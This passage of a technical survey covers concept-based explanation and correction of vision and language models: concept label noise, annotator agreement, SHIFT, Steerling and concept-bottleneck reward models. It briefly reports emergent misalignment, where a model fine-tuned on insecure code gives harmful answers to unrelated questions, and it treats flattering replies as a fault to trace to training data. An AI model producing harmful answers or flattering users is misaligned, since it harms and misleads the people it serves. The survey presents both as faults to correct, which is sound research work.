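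The losses were very uneven. About 23% of concepts lost more accuracy than average, and with 40% of labels flipped, the network was right about these only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the rest. These vulnerable concepts also mattered most, since they included the five with the largest weights for 189 of the 200 species. This is probably because a network trained on mostly false positives learns to predict "absent", which is correct for most attributes of a species but not for the ones that identify it.

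Park and colleagues propose two repairs. One is sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights $w$ that still work after a small change $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_w \max_{\|\varepsilon\| \le \rho} \ell(w + \varepsilon)$$

It raised species accuracy by 3.9 points with 20% of labels flipped and by 4.7 points with none flipped, so it looks more like a general improvement to training than a fix for label noise.

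The other repair is to correct the concepts the model is least certain about. With 20% of labels flipped, ten such corrections per photograph raised accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0%, while ten random corrections raised it to 62.1%. An oracle made these corrections, but a person may be unsure about the same concepts as the model, especially if the body part is hidden.

Real labeling mistakes, which aren't random, may reduce accuracy less than random flips do. In Saralajew and colleagues' audit, a bottleneck trained on the workers' answers identified 58.2% of species, compared with 72.6% for one trained on species labels. Accuracy was 14 points lower when 18% of the labels differed, whereas in Park and colleagues' experiment it fell 24 points when 20% were flipped. The comparison is rough because the networks differed.

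### Doctors and dermoscopic features

Experts still disagree when they label concepts. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022), five dermatologists looked for features of melanoma in 200 magnified images of skin lesions, about half of them melanomas. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and works for more than two people.

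| Feature | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Shiny white streaks | 0.55 |
| Asymmetrical structure (yes or no) | 0.49 |
| Atypical pigment network | 0.42 |
| Asymmetrical structure (0, 1 or 2 axes) | 0.36 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.35 |
| Blue-black pigmentation | 0.18 |
| Structureless brown areas | 0.05 |

If each doctor sees a feature in half of the images, two doctors with a kappa of 0.4 disagree on 30% of the images. At a kappa of 0.05, they disagree on 47.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

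Results vary between studies. In *Dermoscopy of Melanomas on the Trunk and Extremities in Asians*, two observers reached kappas of 0.55 to 0.80 on a similar list. In *Exploring Small-Diameter Melanomas*, four of the dermatologists reached moderate agreement on atypical pigment networks with a colleague who had over 20 years' experience, and one scored 0.20 or less.

*Dermoscopy of skin metastases in advanced cancer* reports agreement above 90% for nearly all features, but these percentages are not corrected for agreement by chance. The lowest was 83%, for the colour tan. If each observer saw tan in a tenth of the images, they would agree 82% of the time by chance alone.

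No laboratory test can establish whether a skin lesion has a blue-white veil, the way a biopsy can establish whether it is a melanoma. For many medical concepts, agreement between experts is the closest available measure of accuracy. One doctor might well reverse another's correction to "blue-white veil" in a concept bottleneck model.

Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues recommend that diagnostic rules for non-experts use only features that most dermatologists identify easily. The designer of a bottleneck could likewise drop the concepts that people label unreliably, but Parisini and colleagues found that removing concepts usually increases leakage.

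### Labelling words and labelling documents

The best timing data come from text. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances* (Raghavan, Madani and Jones, 2006), people sorted documents by topic and judged whether single words or short phrases would help to recognise the topic. They took an average of 2.8 seconds to judge a word and 14.3 seconds to sort a document. The average kappa for the word judgements was 0.68.

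People found 65% of the 20 words ranked most useful by a program with access to all the labels, and 58% of the words they chose were on that list. For a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents, the figures were 38% and 35%.

Labelling words was quicker than labelling documents, but it didn't feel easier. On a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 is very easy, participants rated words 3.8 and documents 4.2, and those who knew little about a topic found words very hard. One participant didn't realise that "ct" stood for "cents" in company earnings reports until she had read some. She still identified 14 of the 20 useful words, though she often confused reports about earnings with those about acquisitions.

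Speed per label also matters less than how much a model learns per minute of labelling. Raghavan and colleagues used judgements they had already collected to simulate a system that asks for one document label and shows ten words in each round. At the measured speeds, seven rounds take up to about 300 seconds, and labelling 22 documents without any words takes 315 seconds. The table compares the two methods by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

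| Topic | 7 documents | 7 documents and words | 22 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Ten news topics (average) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Labelling words always helped when the number of labelled documents was the same. When people spent about the same amount of time, labelling more documents was slightly to moderately better on four of the six rows. Labelling words was far better for Hurricane Mitch, a topic with an obvious vocabulary, and somewhat better for the news topics, where the useful words came from written topic descriptions instead of participants.

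People labeled words faster than documents because there is less to read. The answer format can't explain the difference, since both tasks needed only a simple choice. The advantage may disappear with pictures, because someone has to look at the same photograph whether they are checking for water or for a waterbird.

Concept questions can still make a task possible for people without expertise. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) describes a system for identifying birds with the help of people who don't know the species but can say whether the belly is black. A classifier combines their answers with its own predictions. The system assumes that people's errors don't depend on the image, but this is doubtful because some images hide parts of the bird's body. Lay people found even the attributes of trees too hard to identify, so another system asked them which trees looked alike.

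### Yes-or-no answers about saliency maps

Pixel-level feedback can also use short answers. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, present a method called Crayon, for which 5,893 online workers answered questions in two forms:

- **Saliency maps.** Two people saw the map for each training image and answered a question such as "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" The method ignored images on which they disagreed.
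- **Units.** People saw the image patches that most strongly activated each unit in a late layer and said whether each patch was on the bird. The method removed units whose patches mostly got a "no", then retrained the last layer.

For the saliency maps, let $M$ be the original network's map and $M'$ the map of the network in training, with a sum over pixels. If people approved the map, training penalises brightness outside the old highlight. If they rejected it, training penalises brightness inside:

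$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{yes}} = \sum M'(1 - M), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{no}} = \sum M' M$$

The researchers compared the results with those of methods that use masks or boxes. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on a set of face images where hair colour misleadingly predicts smiling.

| Feedback | Waterbirds | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 32.6% |
| Masks (best of four methods) | 64.6% | 42.2% |
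| Boxes | 66.4% | 33.3% |
| Yes or no, units | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Yes or no, saliency maps | 72.3% | 83.3% |
| Yes or no, both | 76.0% | 84.4% |

The masks and boxes must have done worse because of how each method uses its feedback. Lee, Payani and Chau suggest that forcing a smooth saliency map to match a mask of zeros and ones harms training. Human error can't explain the difference, because the masks and boxes came from the datasets or from a program. A lack of information can't explain it either, because a saliency map and an outline of the bird are enough to work out whether the highlight is on the bird.

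Crayon comes closest to directly comparing concept and pixel feedback from people, because it uses the same kind of answer for both to correct the same network. On Waterbirds, people gave 2,060 answers about units and 9,590 about saliency maps. But worst-group accuracy still reached about 70% with maps for only 500 images, or 1,000 answers, so pixel feedback did at least as well per answer as concept feedback.

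The concept form was a weak version of concept feedback, though, because people only judged whether a patch was on the bird. They didn't name a concept or say that water was irrelevant. The researchers also don't report how long the work took or how often the two workers disagreed about a map. None of these studies had people give both named concepts and masks for the same fault, with equal time for each.

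Much of the ease that people attribute to concepts may therefore come from short answers. The dermatologists agreed better on whether a lesion was asymmetrical than on the number of axes, although the concept was the same. Asking for probabilities made CUB's attributes slower to label. But a short answer about a single image can't cover many images at once, as a phrase such as "water background" can.

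### Vision-language models as annotators

A model that can answer questions about pictures can also label concepts, at almost no cost per label. In *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024) asked LLaVA-1.5, an open model far weaker than current ones, whether each bird in Waterbirds had each of the 112 CUB attributes. On average across attributes, the model found 92% of the cases that CUB labels as present, but only 21% of its "yes" answers matched CUB's labels. Some of the mismatches may be errors in the labels, which often mark as absent attributes that workers saw, but such errors can hardly explain them all.

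A bottleneck trained on LLaVA's answers reached 80.8% accuracy on its worst group, compared with 85.0% for one trained on CUB's labels. The gap in average accuracy was larger, at 83.8% against 98.4%. With only two classes, a model can be accurate despite many wrong labels if the mistakes are consistent. When LLaVA labelled concepts written by language models instead of CUB's concepts, average accuracy rose to 94.2%.

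A bottleneck that used CLIP's similarity scores directly had a much lower worst-group result, 31.6%. The researchers had chosen 112 concepts that described only the bird, but a classifier could still tell from CLIP's scores whether the background was land or water 72.8% of the time. When the scores came from a network trained on CUB's yes-or-no labels, the classifier was right 53.0% of the time, close to guessing.

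LLaVA also labeled objects with properties of their surroundings. It labeled 21% of can openers as wooden, often because they lay on wooden tables. After the researchers used other models to remove the background, the figure fell to 3%.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) gave the experts' concept lists to several systems that label concepts by machine, so that only the labelling differed. On some tasks, the machine labels differed markedly from the experts', and models could predict the right class from poor concepts.

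When newer models are tested against CUB's labels, mistakes in those labels still affect the scores. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) turns the dataset's annotations into 824,104 questions, most of them multiple choice, and treats the worker's answer as correct for the attribute questions. If a worker guessed the colour of a hidden tail, a model has to make the same guess to be marked correct.

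## Concept explanation and correction in language models

The case against using pixels as units of explanation is weaker for text, where the smallest unit of input is a word. A map that highlights "rude" in a restaurant review shows what the model responded to as well as where. Raghavan and colleagues' participants judged single words, which are input features that already have a meaning. An instruction such as "ignore the word 'she'" is as easy to give as "ignore the water", and a program can carry it out exactly.

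Many of the properties people care about are spread across a passage rather than contained in a single word. A biography can reveal its subject's gender through a first name, a women's college or a husband, so deleting "she" leaves plenty of evidence. Tone, topic and intent are spread out in the same way. Concepts are useful for text mainly because they group many wordings under one name.

Text also makes it practical to change one concept and leave the rest alone, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. This is hard with photographs, but editing a sentence this way takes only ordinary writing skill.

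### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink et al., 2022) provides a test for concept explanations, built from 2,299 real restaurant reviews. Online workers rewrote the reviews to make the food, service, ambiance or noise good, bad or unmentioned, and tried to keep everything else the same. For example, "excellent lobster" might become "terrible lobster", while the praise for the decor and the complaint about the waiter stay. The originals and rewrites total 15,089 texts. For each text, five workers labelled each aspect as positive, negative or impossible to tell, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars.

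For 99% of the edits, the majority label for the aspect matched the one the editor intended. At least three of the five workers agreed on the star rating for 88% of the texts.

If $x$ is a review, $x'$ its edited version and $\mathcal{N}$ a classifier that predicts the stars, the effect of the edit on the classifier is simply

$$\mathcal{N}(x') - \mathcal{N}(x)$$

An explanation method has to predict this difference without seeing $x'$. Changing the food from bad to good raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average and the predictions of a classifier built on BERT, an older language model, by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42, so the classifier seems to give service more weight than people do, which a good concept explanation should reveal.

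Most of the methods did badly. The table shows errors for the BERT classifier, where lower is better.

| Method | Error in direction | Error in size |
|---|---|---|
| Another review with the target labels | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Linear model of the output, fitted to aspect labels | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Repeated concept erasure | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| SHAP values for concepts | 1.11 | 0.56 |
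| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The first row is a simple baseline that uses only the classifier's outputs. It predicts how better food would change the output for a review by comparing that output with the one for a different review, which has the same other aspects but better food. Only erasure predicted the direction of the change slightly better, and no method predicted its size better. The linear model scored best on a third measure, which combines direction and size.

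However, the comparison puts TCAV at a disadvantage. Some edits improve the food and others make it worse, and TCAV had no information about which kind each edit was. A method that produces much the same estimate for both kinds can be right about only one of them. Erasure also lacked this information, but it starts from the review's own activations, so removing "food" can lower the prediction for a favourable review and raise it for an unfavourable one.

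For a text classifier, it may be best to edit some sentences instead of producing an explanation. CEBaB's workers earned 25 cents per edit, so a hundred edits would cost $25 in wages.

### Removing units that a person judges irrelevant

Edited texts can expose a fault but don't correct it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Reweighting can't correct this because there are no female professors or male nurses to weight more heavily, and a Clarify user would find no mistakes to describe.

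Their method, SHIFT, uses sparse autoencoders at every layer of Pythia-70M, the small language model underneath the classifier:

1. A gradient calculation estimates how much the classifier's loss would change if each autoencoder unit were set to zero. This left 67 units that mattered.
2. The researchers read the passages that activated each unit most strongly, looked at which words the unit made more or less likely, and decided whether it was relevant to the profession.
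3. They set the irrelevant units to zero. There were 55 of them, including units that promoted female-associated language.
4. Optionally, they trained the classifier further on the same biased biographies.

The result was tested on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The last column shows how often the output matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Worst group correct | Output matches gender |
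|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| Predicts from concept scores alone | 83.3% | 67.7% | 60.1% |
| 55 units removed by hand | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| 55 units chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 41.5% | 73.2% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

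The hand-picked units did as well on average as units chosen by a program with access to gender labels, and better on the worst group. Retraining on biased data restored the shortcut in Enouen and Galhotra's bottleneck but not here, presumably because the removed units covered most of the gender signal.

SHIFT connects reading concept explanations to correcting the network more closely than Clarify does. The researchers also tried to judge the network's ordinary neurons, but gave up because almost none had a recognisable meaning. The neurons also did worse than the autoencoder's features when a program rather than a person chose them, so the autoencoder's advantage comes partly from separating gender from profession more cleanly.

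SHIFT took only 67 decisions, but the people who made them had also chosen gender as the fault to correct. Marks and colleagues say the method works even when users don't know the unwanted signal in advance. That is plausible, since a unit that responds to "she" has nothing to do with nursing, but a proper test would need judges who hadn't designed the problem.

Later work has mostly taken the person out. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates the choice of units and uses SHIFT to grade autoencoders, by the share of the possible improvement they achieve:

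$$\frac{A_{\text{after removal}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{original}}}$$

With Marks and colleagues' figures for profession, this is (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also replaces human judgement with a rule that uses balanced data to choose the units. These are tests of autoencoders and provide no evidence about human feedback. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the manual step. Its method ranks units by their weight in a sparse linear classifier, and the researchers then pick out those related to gender. The method needs fewer units and much less computing time than SHIFT.

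### Removing directions during training

In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) apply a similar judgement earlier, during fine-tuning. People inspect directions in a language model's activations and choose the ones that represent unwanted concepts. While the model trains on a new task, a projection removes those directions, so the model has to learn the task without them. Casademunt and colleagues use the same kind of projection as P-ClArC, but stop applying it after training.

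One test of concept ablation concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Ablation cut these answers about tenfold without changing the training data or making the model worse at the narrow task. Nobody had to write or label examples of good behaviour, but someone had to recognise the unwanted concept from the text that activates it.

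### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Guide Labs, a company that builds language models around named concepts, doubts that trained autoencoders find real structure in a model. It cites a 2026 paper by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues in which random versions of autoencoders matched fully trained ones on interpretability, concept detection and editing. Guide Labs would benefit commercially if rival methods failed, but the result is serious for anyone who relies on units looking meaningful. A random autoencoder would be a useful control for SHIFT.

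Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, compared an autoencoder with a much simpler method for correcting a model on a medical task. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose language model, read 400 patient cases and missed 79 of the 144 that needed urgent attention. The researchers found 3,695 autoencoder units associated with hazards and set the top 20 to the levels typical of urgent cases the model had caught, but this changed none of its answers. The simpler method added one direction to the model's activations, the average for caught cases minus the average for missed ones. At the highest strength, it corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made the model miss 4 of the 65 urgent cases it had caught.

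The autoencoder was poor, though. It was trained on text from only those 400 cases, and it was not very sparse, with an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 units active at once. The simple direction also had an advantage because it was calculated from the same hazards it was used to correct.

Basu and colleagues also found that a linear classifier could separate hazards from harmless cases using Qwen's activations. It scored a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless case 98.2% of the time. They conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge that it fails to act on. But doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazards and only 68 of the 256 harmless cases, while the rest were real patient messages. A classifier that only detected whether a doctor wrote the message would score about 83% on the same measure. The classifier may therefore be relying partly on writing style, much as classifiers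 trained on Waterbirds use the background to identify birds.

### A language model built on named concepts

Like the designers of concept bottleneck models, Guide Labs avoids the search for concepts by fixing them before training. Its Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, has 33,732 named concepts. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how it works. A language model normally turns an internal state $h$ directly into a score for each possible word. Steerling first splits the state into three parts:

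$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat k$ is the contribution of the named concepts, $\hat u$ is the contribution of about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The final step is linear, so each word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from each concept and the remainder.

The three parts add up exactly to the original state because the remainder $\varepsilon$ contains everything the concepts miss, so the concepts are not a strict bottleneck. Training randomly drops the remainder to discourage the model from relying on it. The company also measures the share of each prediction that passes through concepts, counting both named and unnamed ones. If the named concepts contribute 1 to a word's score, the unnamed ones 6 and the remainder 1, the share is 7/8, although the named concepts account for only 1/8.

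Labelling was automatic. A language model tagged passages, a clustering step merged the tags into concepts, and a smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages. Each label covers a passage, so training only requires the concept to appear somewhere in it. If $k_t$ is the predicted probability of the concept at word $t$, the probability for the passage is

$$1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

Three words at 0.5 each give 0.875. This suits properties such as tone, which no single word has to carry.

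Guide Labs showed eight raters the words most typical of each concept's passages and asked them to score several possible names for the concept from 1 to 5. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by people 3.50, and names of different concepts with similar labels 2.72. This is good evidence that the automatic names fit the labelled passages. It doesn't show that Steerling's own units respond to what the names describe, because the words came from the training text and not from the model.

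In Guide Labs' own comparison, Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven standard benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with two to 16 times as much computation, scored between 48.2 and 67.3. The company also reports that adding concepts lowers performance by the same small amount regardless of model size.

### Steering the model through its concepts

Clarity, a chat service based on Steerling, opened to invited users in June 2026. It lists the concepts behind each part of an answer and lets the user amplify or suppress any of them. In one example from *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026), amplifying "Marine Sea Life" shifted an answer about African animals towards fish. In another, the model described a computer scientist as a man, and suppressing "Person-Role Nouns" made the description gender-neutral.

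To amplify a concept, the program adds its vector to the model's activations. To suppress a concept, it subtracts the vector and also lowers the scores of the words the concept favours. It leaves other words alone because plain subtraction raises the scores of words the concept disfavours, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains. For instance, suppressing a concept about publishing promoted the word "breakpoints".

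Plant and Guo write that the gender-neutral description gives more confidence in using the chatbot for hiring. It shouldn't give much, because the user removed a class of nouns from one answer and the model could still prefer men when it ranks applications.

Guide Labs also makes larger claims. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents concept control as a replacement for thousands of safety training examples, and its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) recommends tracing a harmful answer to the concepts behind it and then suppressing them.

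Basu and colleagues tested an earlier version of Steerling than the one in Clarity. It detected 47 of the 132 hazards written by doctors and missed 85. For each case, they changed the 20 concepts most associated with that kind of hazard. The best setting switched these concepts off, although switching them on is what should help. It corrected 17 misses but lost 25 correct detections, while switching off random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29.

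The model could barely do the task even before steering, so this result is not clear evidence that concept steering fails. Among the real patient messages, it flagged a third of the hazards and a third of the harmless ones. After the random change, it flagged 31% of the hazards it had previously missed and 38% of those it had caught, so its first answer hardly predicted its second. The model had little knowledge for the right concept to bring out. A fairer test would use a task on which the model makes consistent mistakes.

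### From a concept to the training data

Another way to correct a language model is to find the training examples that taught it the fault. Influence functions estimate how the loss $L$ on a test example would change if a training example $z$ counted slightly more:

$$-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. *Concept Influence* (2026) replaces the test loss with the activation of a concept vector on the test input. Given one flattering reply, the ordinary method tends to find training texts with similar wording. Searching with a vector for flattery should instead find texts that teach the model to flatter, whatever their wording.

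Any error in the vector also affects the search. For example, if the vector for "flattery" overlaps with politeness, deleting the most influential examples will also remove polite ones.

Guide Labs found $H^{-1}$ impractical to compute for a model as large as Steerling. Clarity instead shows the training passages most similar to an answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes this as a proxy for influence, not a causal account. A similar passage may have had no effect on the answer, so deleting it may not correct the answer.

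### Scoring answers through named concepts

Concepts can also shape a language model through the feedback it learns from. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score $r$. People choose the better of two answers, and in the usual method training fits the scores so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A reward model's single score doesn't show why one answer was preferred to another. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna et al., 2025) has the model first predict named concepts, such as helpfulness and correctness, and then calculate the score from them. Suppose the score is helpfulness plus twice correctness. An answer with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for correctness scores 1.7, and one with 0.6 and 0.8 scores 2.2. The second should be preferred about 62% of the time, and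 a reader can see that this is because of its higher correctness. As in any concept bottleneck, leakage could make this explanation misleading, for example if the helpfulness value also encoded the answer's length.

Labelling every concept for every pair of answers takes a lot of work, so the method collects only the labels predicted to be most informative. Laguna and colleagues report that it learns the concepts from fewer labels than simpler strategies require, with no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences. Fewer labels save effort only if each one is still quick to give, but checking whether an answer is correct can take much longer than saying which of two answers seems better.

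It would help if people rated single attributes more consistently than overall quality. CEBaB allows an indirect comparison because its workers judged both. They failed to reach a majority on 1.4% of the aspect labels and 12% of the star ratings. Part of this gap arises because aspects had three options and stars had five. Five people answering at random would fail to reach a majority 37% of the time with three options and 71% of the time with five. Workers still agreed more on aspects after accounting for this difference, failing about 4% as often as random guessers would, compared with 17% for stars.

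That is a point in favour of attributes, but restaurant aspects are unusually easy to judge. Workers had written most of the texts to make one aspect clear. A split between four and five stars also counts as a disagreement, although it hardly matters. Helpfulness is much vaguer than noise, so asking whether an answer is helpful may be more like asking for a star rating than asking whether a restaurant was loud.
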